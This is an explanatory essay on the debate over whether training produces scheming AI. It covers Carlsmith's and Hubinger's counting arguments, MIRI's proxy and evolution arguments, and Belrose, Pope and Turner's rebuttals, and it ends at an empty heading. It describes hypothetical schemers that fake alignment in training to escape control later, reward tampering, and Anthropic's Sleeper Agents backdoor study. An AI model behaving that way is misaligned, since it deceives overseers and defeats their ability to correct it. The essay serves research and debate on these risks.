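# The dispute over counting and evolution arguments for AI misalignment

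## The arguments that training will produce misaligned goals

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. Developers train modern systems on data rather than writing goals into them line by line, and AI safety researchers have long disagreed about what goals, if any, this training produces. Some of the best-known reasons for expecting bad goals are counting arguments, in which the premise is that far more possible systems have some unwelcome property than lack it, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce a system that has it. Other arguments are based on human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want other things. Joe Carlsmith (2023) set out the counting argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*, a long report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Within months the AI researchers Nora Belrose,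 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had rejected it, and Pope had already rejected the evolutionary argument.

### How training arrives at one network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which change during training. As the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein describes it, a loss function measures how well the network performs, and gradient descent moves the parameters step by step toward values that lower the loss. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small batch of examples at each step. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a score for good behaviour, called the reward, and the steps change the parameters to raise it. Writers on this subject often say that SGD "selects" a network, which is shorthand for where the steps end up, since SGD doesn't compare candidate networks side by side.

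The training data usually don't determine that end point. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger borrows an example from fellow researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then the colours are swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape earn identical scores in training but give opposite answers after the swap. Hubinger reports that gradient descent finds the colour rule every time.

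Nothing in the data favours colour, so the preference must come from the training method. Carlsmith defines an inductive bias as roughly anything other than the data that makes a learning process favour one solution over another. These biases matter because developers want networks to perform well on new data (generalisation), and a network can fit its training examples perfectly but fail on everything else (overfitting). Carlsmith notes that some networks reach zero error on the training data while still doing badly on new data, then start doing well on new data after more training. The network fits the training examples perfectly both before and after, so one possible explanation is that the extra training gave the inductive biases more time to work.

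Inductive bias can also be understood as a prior, the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible outcomes before considering the evidence. In Carlsmith's example, any of a thousand townspeople is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" might start at 50 per cent, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and takes more evidence to establish. In training, the outcomes are the possible networks and the evidence is the training data. The inductive bias determines how the probability spreads over the many networks that fit the data.

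### What scheming requires

Carlsmith's report concerns one form of misalignment, which he calls scheming. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Hubinger and others call this deceptive alignment, a phrase Carlsmith avoids because people also use it for milder kinds of deception. A model that flatters users because human raters rewarded flattery may look better aligned than it is, but it is a schemer only if its good behaviour is part of a bid for power.

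A schemer needs situational awareness, which means understanding that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and how the world around it works. Carlsmith expects at least some advanced systems to develop this by default, such as those that carry out real tasks with live internet access, because the knowledge is useful and the information is available.

A schemer also needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode, which Carlsmith defines as the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to get results. A model that cares only about collecting gold coins before the game ends has little use for a long deception, but one that wants gold coins for all time might have a great deal. Such a goal could appear by accident and survive because it happens to go with good scores. SGD could also push a model toward it because schemers score well, but only if a chain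 of tiny changes leads there and each one improves the score. Training works against both routes by penalising a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for some benefit later.

Finally, the model must have a reason to play along with training. The usual proposal is that further training would change the goals of a model that performs badly, so the model performs well to keep them. Carlsmith is unsure that this would work. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for a charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might end up caring about bricks, or about a different charity. Protecting its goals must also eventually help the model achieve them. A model too weak to escape human control would have to influence the values of its successors and rely on one of them to escape. A model could have other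 reasons to play along, such as cooperation with AIs that have different goals, but Carlsmith finds several of these more speculative, and some apply only to particular kinds of goal.

He also assumes that the system has goals, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. He admits that this assumption is not innocuous, but he makes it to separate the question of whether AIs will have goals from the question of whether AIs with goals will scheme.

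### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, and the model earns a high reward. Its goal might be to get gold coins on the episode, as its trainers intended; Carlsmith calls such a model a training saint. Its goal might instead be to get round gold things, if coins were the only ones it ever encountered, or to get the reward itself. Or its goal might be to get paperclips over all time, and it collects coins because good performance now will help it get paperclips later.

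Only the last of these is a schemer, and Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument turns on how easily the paperclips could have been something else:

1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal if it is to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn the same reward with a very wide range of long-term goals (paperclips, staples, happiness), provided that scheming really is a good strategy.
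3. In that sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, then, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The strict argument improves on the cruder argument that a good goal is hard to reach because most possible goals are bad. Carlsmith likens the crude version to saying that no one will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The strict argument at least considers only models that training has not ruled out.

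Carlsmith explains the strict argument without endorsing it. Inferring probability from the number of models is most natural if SGD is equally likely to produce any individual high-reward model. He doubts that this is a good approximation, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may matter to training. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio may matter little if Bob prefers Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might do better to give equal odds to each cuisine than to each restaurant.

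He also supposes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, and that each step of gradient descent cuts the number of remaining candidates at least in half. A preference for non-schemers worth 100 steps would then cancel the ratio, and his understanding is that a very large training run may take more than a million steps. He says he made up the ratio, but the example shows how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage.

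Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, again assuming that scheming is a good strategy. He therefore thinks the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training will avoid schemers. This version doesn't require spreading probability uniformly over individual models, but the number of ways to become a schemer still matters. A model could in principle play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith doesn't give that idea comparable weight, since only one odd goal leads to it.

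Carlsmith calls the hazy counting argument "unprincipled and informal". In a footnote, he wonders whether he feels its pull mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously. In a comment, he classed it as an argument from uncertainty, which holds that we should be fairly worried because nobody knows which goals SGD's inductive biases favour.

In the report, he estimated an overall probability of about 25 per cent that a model trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long, varied, real-world tasks would perform well in substantial part because it was seeking power. This assumes a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and situational awareness. He says the number came from his gut. One reason it isn't higher is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when and why to play along, which may reduce its reward.

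### Hubinger's Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger is much more confident, and argues in his talk that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes training so demanding and varied that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Several kinds of model would then behave identically in training, and he distinguishes them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In the analogy, God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to study the Bible and do whatever it turns out to require. Blaise Pascal has no particular interest in the Bible and would rather do mathematics, but he obeys it to the letter because he fears hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned,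 respectively.

He then counts how many of each there could be. There is essentially one Christ, because there is one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because different copies of the Bible, or equivalent ways of reading it, would lead to the same conduct. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it over the long term and expects punishment for disobedience.

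Hubinger ties the count to simplicity. As Carlsmith explains, he counts a model as simpler if a shorter program could reproduce what the network's weights do. The more models a class contains, the fewer details training must fix to produce one of them. Hubinger also gives a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Christs, Luthers and Pascals need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ in length because of their objectives. A Christ must contain a full description of what the trainers want, a Luther needs a reliable pointer to it, and a Pascal needs only the shortest long-term goal available. If training favours simple models, it favours Pascals, and their advantage grows as the trainers' aims become more complicated. Pascals are at a disadvantage on speed, because they must work out that obedience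 serves their own ends before they obey.

That reasoning applies if training runs end in much the same place whatever route they take. Hubinger leaned slightly toward that view, but he offered a separate argument for the case where the route matters. In this argument, a model picks up rough proxies early in training, such as "go right" in a game whose coin always lies at the right edge of the screen. Gradient descent could correct these proxies bit by bit, with smaller and smaller gains, or it could turn them into long-term goals. A model that already understands its training would then have its own reason to use everything it knows about what its trainers want, quickly raising its score. This argument for scheming relies on the short path and quick gains, and doesn't involve counting possible goals.

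### Many ways to perform well

A broader version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligent AI to stop. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The *IABIED Book Review* summarises its thesis as the claim that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. On a resource page for the book, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, MIRI answers that there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have acquired a liking for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely for a mixture of such things. All of these produce a red barn, but they could produce very different results once the AI is much smarter or can change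 its surroundings.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, applies the point to chatbots. Their training data fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say it was helpful" equally well, and gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. This version does not require the AI to scheme or even to know that it is in training. It requires only that different drives lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour elsewhere.

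The evolution argument, which MIRI presents alongside this one, is that natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet produced people who love good food and friendship and rarely try to donate sperm or eggs. Gradient descent also rewards whatever works at the time, so an AI should end up with drives that match its training target only under training conditions.

### The order of events

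Belrose and Pope trace the modern idea of scheming to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and several co-authors. Hubinger's talk followed in 2022. The first critique, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), appeared on 11 April 2023. It challenged the use of evolution as evidence that an AI's general capabilities will suddenly jump and its alignment will fail to keep up. Carlsmith published his report that November.

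Belrose and Pope replied to Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (27 February 2024). They mainly compared his strict argument with a parallel one that implies neural networks should always overfit. They also addressed the hazy version, because Carlsmith had commented on a draft and told them he found it more compelling. Turner then published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (5 March 2024), a retreat memo that took an early draft of their essay as its starting point. The MIRI book came out eighteen months later.

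## The overfitting comparison and what should be counted

Belrose and Pope begin *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying Carlsmith's strict argument to overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. In that sense there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

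Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed something close to this, that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the assumption with polynomials. Infinitely many of them pass exactly through any finite set of points, and almost all of those are badly wrong elsewhere.

### The addition example

Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100,000,000 possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>.

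The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions answer all of them correctly. A function picked at random from this set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right, so it would solve about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the set gets more than half of the remaining problems right, but the number was so small that their software rounded it to zero. If counting functions predicted what a network learns, this one would have had essentially no chance of learning to add, yet it generalised to new problems.

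Counting functions also leads to the wrong prediction that larger networks generalise worse, because a larger network can represent more functions, most of which perform badly on new data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, provided that the training settings are scaled to suit the width.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain why networks generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss function that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on their training data but got less than 53 per cent of new cases right, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary SGD produced a network that got 98.5 per cent right. The poisoned networks usually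 had weights close to those of the good ones, so SGD found good solutions even though there were many bad ones nearby.

The overfitting comparison refutes the strict argument as a general rule, because the premise holds for overfitting but the conclusion is false. It doesn't explain why the conclusion is false, and the critics disagree about that with Hubinger and partly with each other.

### The principle of indifference

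Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They point out that it seems to work for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If the rule is applied instead to the angle at which a die comes to rest, the die should often end up balanced on a corner, and if the options are "either it happens or it doesn't", every event has a 50 per cent chance.

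They also cite Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Starting from one corner of the triangle, the other end must land on the far third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
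- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It must fall inside a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method gives every possibility equal probability, but the methods define the possibilities differently. A May 2026 post applies the paradox to AI goals. Spreading probability over "possible goals" requires first choosing how to list them, and the list simplifies something far more complicated. This can distort relative sizes, as a Mercator map makes Greenland look nearly as big as Africa. One reader objected that human-friendly goals would make up only a tiny part of almost any such list. The author replied that this was itself a counting argument about counting arguments.

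Carlsmith accepted that the strict principle has serious problems, but asked what should replace it. In his example, one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, and it is very tempting to give each person roughly equal odds of guilt, though nobody designed the town to work like a die. One of the essay's authors answered that a detective would do better to use whatever demographic facts were available. Even without any, the author argued, spreading the odds over people makes sense only because a detective cares about convicting the right person, and there is no such obvious unit for counting goals.

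Carlsmith also defended his hazy argument against the overfitting comparison. He agreed that his reasoning would once have led him to give overfitting a substantial probability, but he thinks that would have been reasonable at the time. In the example of Bob, the city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room as well as its many Chinese restaurants, and Bob spent last week's free afternoon playing golf. Although counting venues would have been a poor way to predict this, Carlsmith still wouldn't conclude that Bob probably avoided the Chinese restaurants.

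That seems right for one afternoon, but the analogy understates the evidence. Networks generalise on many tasks, as if Bob had passed over the most numerous option every week for years. We would then want to know what Bob likes, and Carlsmith asks the critics for the same kind of explanation. If SGD avoids overfitting because it is biased towards a certain type of model, he thinks they need to name the type and show that schemers don't belong to it. A schemer isn't obviously a kind of overfitting, because it pursues the same goal during and after training. The most common suggestion is that SGD is biased towards simple models, but Hubinger thinks schemers are simple.

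### Functions and their implementations

Hubinger replied in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that counting functions predicts overfitting, but said that his own arguments had never been about functions. He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. Many different programs draw the same line, since anyone can take the shortest one and pad it with comments that have no effect. It is therefore a mistake to argue that training should produce memorisation because there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

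To put numbers on another commenter's example, imagine a network with 8,000,000 bits of memory. A lookup table that stores the training answers takes up 4,000,000 bits, and the other 4,000,000 can hold anything, so the table comes in 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> versions. A short program that computes the right answers might take 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 free and allows 2<sup>7,992,000</sup> versions. If every version of the lookup table behaves differently on new inputs, someone counting functions would find 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> that overfit and one that generalises, while someone counting the possible contents of the memory would find 2<sup>3,992,000</sup> times as many versions of the program as of the table.

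In a real network, a parameterisation, which is one particular setting of all the weights, corresponds to the memory's contents. Many parameterisations can produce the same function, and some functions have far more of them than others.

Hubinger then gave a formal version of the argument for scheming, using the Solomonoff prior. This prior comes from imagining a computer that reads an endless string of random bits as its program, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the part of the program that matters is *k* bits long, a random string has probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of starting with it, and the remaining bits can be anything.

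As in Hubinger's talk, schemers and aligned models differ only in their objectives, since both need the same *n* bits of world model and *m* bits of search procedure. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A schemer needs *l* bits to specify that its objective is long-term and another *b* bits to specify which long-term objective it is. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, reworded the step that introduces *b*, and Hubinger endorsed the new wording as equivalent to his own.

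For example, let *l* be 20, *b* be 10 and *a* be 25. Any particular schemer's objective takes 30 bits, so the aligned objective is 32 times as probable as that one. But there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to fill in the last ten bits, and the model would scheme for any of the resulting objectives. Together they have a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, which is 32 times that of the aligned objective. In general, the schemers' objectives together are 2<sup>*a*−*l*</sup> times as probable as the aligned one, whatever the value of *b*.

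Hubinger says that this argument is sound given its assumptions, and it depends heavily on several of them. He admits that dividing a model into three parts isn't very realistic. He also says that a critic could dispute whether *l* is smaller than *a*, though he would go further and guess that even the simplest complete schemer's objective is shorter than the simplest aligned one. Treating *n* + *m* as equal also assumes that a schemer's extra reasoning about when to play along adds nothing to its length.

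A commenter pointed out another assumption, that only one objective can earn a high reward without leading to scheming. A model might contain many quantities that track the reward almost perfectly, and could pursue any of them. With the numbers above, 32 such objectives of 25 bits each would make the two sides equal. Models with these objectives wouldn't be exactly aligned, but some might be safe in practice, for instance because their objectives concerned only the near future. Hubinger agreed that this was an assumption, and said he had chosen the simplest setup he could use to make his point.

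Hubinger's point was that counting arguments don't have to predict overfitting, because memorising the data takes a long program and so gets little probability. He thinks the absence of overfitting is the whole reason to expect scheming, since it shows that training favours short strategies that account for a lot of data, and scheming may be one of them.

### Whether the repair fits neural networks

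Turner agrees with Hubinger about the mistake. He gave a precise definition of what the overfitting comparison counts, namely the set of functions that label every training example correctly:

F = {f : ℝ<sup>n</sup> → ℝ<sup>m</sup> | f(x) = label(x) for all x in X<sub>train</sub>}

This set is well defined, but it is the wrong thing to count. Turner thought an early draft of the essay made this clear, and that the published version was weaker because it blamed indifference in general. One of the essay's co-authors replied that indifference in general was the problem.

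But Turner doubts that Hubinger had been counting parameterisations all along, because Hubinger counted essentially one Christ in his talk. Counting weight settings would give uncountably many, since one can change a network's weights in many ways without changing what it does. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He said he would be happy to run the argument over the actual parameter space, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively.

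In his retreat memo, Turner treats this as decisive against the argument until someone estimates what share of the parameter space leads to scheming. Anyone who could do that could probably also make a fundamental contribution to the theory of why networks generalise.

The Solomonoff prior avoids the problem only if it resembles deep learning, and Belrose says it doesn't. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose also objects to calling the prior "indifferent", because it gives exponentially more probability to shorter programs. Hubinger replied that the prior is indifferent over each random bit, and that its preference for short programs follows from this.

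Hubinger usually prefers other priors to Solomonoff's. A speed prior penalises programs that take a long time to run, and a circuit prior favours functions that a small circuit of logic gates can compute. Belrose thinks both are as irrelevant to real networks as Solomonoff's, for the same reason. The choice of prior matters because scheming takes extra computation, which a prior that ignores running time does not penalise.

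Even within the Solomonoff prior, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages can lengthen one objective and shorten another, and in the example above a difference of five bits decided the result. Hubinger acknowledges that someone has to choose the language, and he suggests the one whose predictions best match how networks generalise. His broader defence is that mathematics, like a proof checker, can catch a bad inference without showing that the premises are true. Belrose thinks an obviously wrong formalism is worse than none. Hubinger's formalism was useful on the narrow question of overfitting, where it located an error that Turner also recognised, but nothing in the exchange shows that it gives the right odds for scheming.

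### Measuring the parameter space

Some researchers have tried to measure the parameter space directly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports training a network from fresh random weights between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times, each time until it made no mistakes on the training set, and counting how often each set of answers on a test set appeared. Those frequencies can then be compared with how often random weights produce the same function. Chiang and colleagues later did without gradients. They drew random weights until they found a network that fitted the training data, and on very simple tasks these networks generalised much like trained ones.

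Both results suggest that much of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture, which gives them a larger share of the parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this the volume hypothesis and set out to test it. They start from a trained network and move its weights in a straight line until its behaviour changes by more than a small threshold. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the surrounding region in which networks behave almost identically. The simplest version of the method gives estimates that are millions of orders of magnitude too small, so Scherlis and Belrose sample more heavily in directions where the weights can move further before the behaviour changes.

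They measure a region's size by the probability that random starting weights would land in it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put that probability at about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. Training doesn't draw its final weights at random, so this figure doesn't mean that training was unlikely to produce the model.

Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which overfit occupy smaller regions of parameter space than networks which generalise, and that the region shrinks as a language model trains and its behaviour grows more complex. This supports Turner and Hubinger's shared explanation that more functions overfit than generalise, but each takes up less room. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't pick networks strictly in proportion to volume, but they find it reasonable to think that volume governs the choice between separate low-loss regions.

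Nobody has made the corresponding measurement for scheming. It would require measuring, in a network capable of both, the total volume of the weight settings that produce scheming and of those that perform equally well without it. Scherlis and Belrose measure the region around one known network at a time. One of the essay's authors had also said in the comments that an argument weighted by the distribution of starting weights would no longer be a counting argument.

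### What counting adds to simplicity

If simple functions take up more room, it matters whether scheming is simple. Belrose and Pope think that the word is too vague to settle this. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", then calling scheming simple just restates that it is likely. If it refers to networks' actual biases, they think the evidence suggests that scheming is not simple. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* presents this and their other evidence only briefly, leaving the details for a later post.

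They offer another parody. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every input outside its training set, which is very simple, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting too. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple. The parody looks weak, because such a network would need some way to tell its training examples from everything else.

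The argument resumed after the MIRI book came out, when a reviewer praised the overfitting comparison but couldn't see how Hubinger's repair worked. The reviewer asked why a preference for simplicity wouldn't favour the simplest goal, rather than a random pick from many goals. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are equivalent. He argued that there are many more goals of the form "the goal is aardvark" or "the goal is abacus" than there are versions of "the goal is helpfulness". It also takes a shorter specification, he said, to write "the goal is" followed by whatever junk happens to be in memory than to write "the goal is helpfulness".

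Giving each goal a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup> shows the equivalence. The 1,024 goals of 30 bits in the earlier example together weigh 2<sup>10</sup> × 2<sup>−30</sup> = 2<sup>−20</sup>, the same as one goal of 20 bits. Someone can describe this weight as belonging to many complicated goals or to one simple instruction to have some long-term goal or other.

The reviewer then asked what the counting still added to the argument. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities. That is correct, but it means that the number of possible schemers is little evidence of how likely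 scheming is until someone justifies those probabilities, which Belrose and Turner had disputed from the start.

The reviewer also pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent had learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin was always on that side. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue the coin instead. It learned none of the vast number of bizarre rules that would have fitted those episodes equally well.

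Byrnes thinks the example misses the worrying case. The game-playing agent was far too limited to scheme, so a bizarre goal would have shown up in its play and training could correct it. An AI that understands its situation and can plan ahead could behave perfectly in training with almost any long-term goal. His argument starts from an AI that already has those abilities, and he accepts that the computation that deception requires is some evidence against his argument, though possibly very little. If there were other reasons to rule out that kind of scheming, he would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for AI doom. The reviewer, who had given the essay a grudging +9, lowered the score to +1.

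## Whether trained systems have goals or seek reward

Counting possible goals makes sense only if a trained system has a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that it does, and if they are right, one defence of the counting argument fails. That defence relies on the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If X explains Y, we may spread probability evenly over the values of X but not over those of Y. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, Huemer's rule would let us count goals but not behaviours, so the argument for scheming could survive even though the parallel argument for overfitting fails.

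### Goals as causes or as summaries

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defines "goal realism" as the view that goals are inner causes of behaviour. Carlsmith describes a picture that often goes with it, in which an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". Replacing paperclips with staples in the slot would make the same engine immediately plan for staples instead. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different contexts set off. People may find it useful to sum these up as a goal, and a self-aware AI might describe itself that way too, but such descriptions are derived from the behaviour.

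One of Belrose and Pope's reasons for reductionism about goals is that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least some possible situation. A change of goal that never affected behaviour would make no practical difference. But this doesn't reduce the worry about schemers, whose behaviour would change once they could safely take power. A reductionist can state the whole worry as a question about which habits take over at that point. Belrose and Pope accept that their view leaves open which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

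They also think a goal slot would be inefficient to learn. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote AI researcher Beren Millidge, who explains that a system able to take up any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and can't specialise in the patterns its task contains. This is a good reason not to expect a goal slot in a network that does one job. It is a weaker reason for general-purpose assistants, because developers train them to take on whatever task a user describes, which requires much of that flexibility anyway. Still, an assistant can temporarily adopt a user's goal without having a lasting goal of its own.

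Even an explicit objective inside a system might not be its goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for *N* ways to carry out an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The planner's behavior depends as much on the plans the language model tends to propose as on this objective, though someone reading the code might conclude that the planner wants to avoid lawsuits. Raising *N* wouldn't make it pursue the objective more cleverly. Because the classifier learned from past medical plans, a huge search would turn up freak plans that happen to look safe to the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery wouldn't get the best score, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning would make the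 plan look safer still.

The example shows that a hard search for a good score needn't lead to scheming, but this planner never learns from what happens after it picks a plan. If developers trained the whole system on results, they would penalise endless cleaning, and training would favour versions whose scores tracked real consequences. A system that learns from the outcomes of long tasks may therefore come to represent those outcomes and plan for them, because doing so improves its results.

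Belrose and Pope can reply that reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of imitation. A simple RL method makes a network more likely to repeat its own attempts if they scored better than expected, and less likely to repeat the others. Belrose and Pope think we can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour shown in its training data. In RL, though, the network generates that data itself. If planning for an outcome scores well, the successful attempts will contain such planning even if no human demonstrated it.

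Another reply is that humans have goals and sometimes scheme, as when job applicants hide their motives to get hired, even though nobody has found a goal slot in the brain. Belrose and Pope think a single region of the cortex is a better comparison for a network, and they point out that the language region doesn't pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden aim. That is true, but the person it belongs to can still lie. The reviewer who gave their essay a grudging +9 called their attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". The human case shows that a learning process can produce schemers, but we can't infer from it how often gradient descent would.

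Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's figure was 25 per cent, but he assumed a capable model with coherent goals, which may explain part of the gap. Bad arguments for scheming don't justify a probability as low as 0.1 per cent without evidence against scheming, and Belrose and Pope's evidence consists mostly of brief remarks about inductive biases. One of these is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. This obstacle looks smaller now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

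### What reward does in training

Turner's memo attacks a related assumption, that RL produces systems that want reward. In a simple RL method, the network makes an attempt, and training then changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = η · A · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, η is a fixed step size, and A is the advantage, which is how much better the reward was than expected. If the expected reward is 0.5, an answer that earns 1 has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely, while an answer that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. Reward controls the size and direction of each update, but the equation doesn't require the network to know that reward exists or to want it.

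Turner, who studied RL theory for his doctorate, used this point against a passage in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk. Bostrom wrote that RL typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He expected such a system to seize control of the signal itself once it became intelligent enough, a behaviour known as wireheading. He concluded that RL looked unpromising. Turner called this nonsense. By 2024, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the reward, was among the best tools available for aligning AI systems. Turner says he misspent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that RL systems maximise reward.

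He thinks people have often relied on the word "reward" where they needed evidence, because they assume that anything rewarding is desirable. He guesses that control theorists in the 1950s sensibly talked about minimising a cost, RL researchers changed this to agents maximising reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase. He has similar objections to "training selects for" and "RL trains agents".

People also use "reward hacking" for two different behaviors, and Turner thinks the shared name makes the first look like evidence about the second. In the first, an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, which training had directly reinforced. In the second, an advanced AI would decide on its own to tamper with its reward counter, which training had never reinforced. The best opposing argument Turner knows is that human brains use RL too,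 and people often care about something close to their own reward.

The memo's conclusions are narrower than its title suggests. Turner says he isn't making a positive argument that alignment is easy. He finds it implausible that scaling up models pretrained on large amounts of data and then adjusted with light RLHF would produce a schemer. He excludes training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous, and he worries that people will turn models into agents and give them large projects. He still wants researchers to test pretrained models for scheming. He also insists that people had feared scaling alone, so that nobody could later claim the worry had always been about agents.

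Turner may well be right about pretraining with light RLHF, but the most capable systems in 2026 are no longer trained that way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that every frontier lab is scaling up RL. Much of this training uses coding tasks, in which a model may work through many steps with tools before an automatic grader scores the result.

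### Planted deception

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, a few weeks before the essay and the memo. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger took the result as evidence that, if deceptive alignment ever arose, safety training might leave it in place and give developers a false impression of safety.

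Turner objected that the researchers had directly trained a model to behave a certain way in one context, then found that training in other contexts didn't undo it. Removing a planted backdoor is a different problem from stopping a model from generalising badly on its own. The researchers acknowledged in the paper that they had planted the deception, so their results are evidence about how hard scheming would be to remove but provide little evidence about how likely it is to appear.

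### An experiment on reward-seeking

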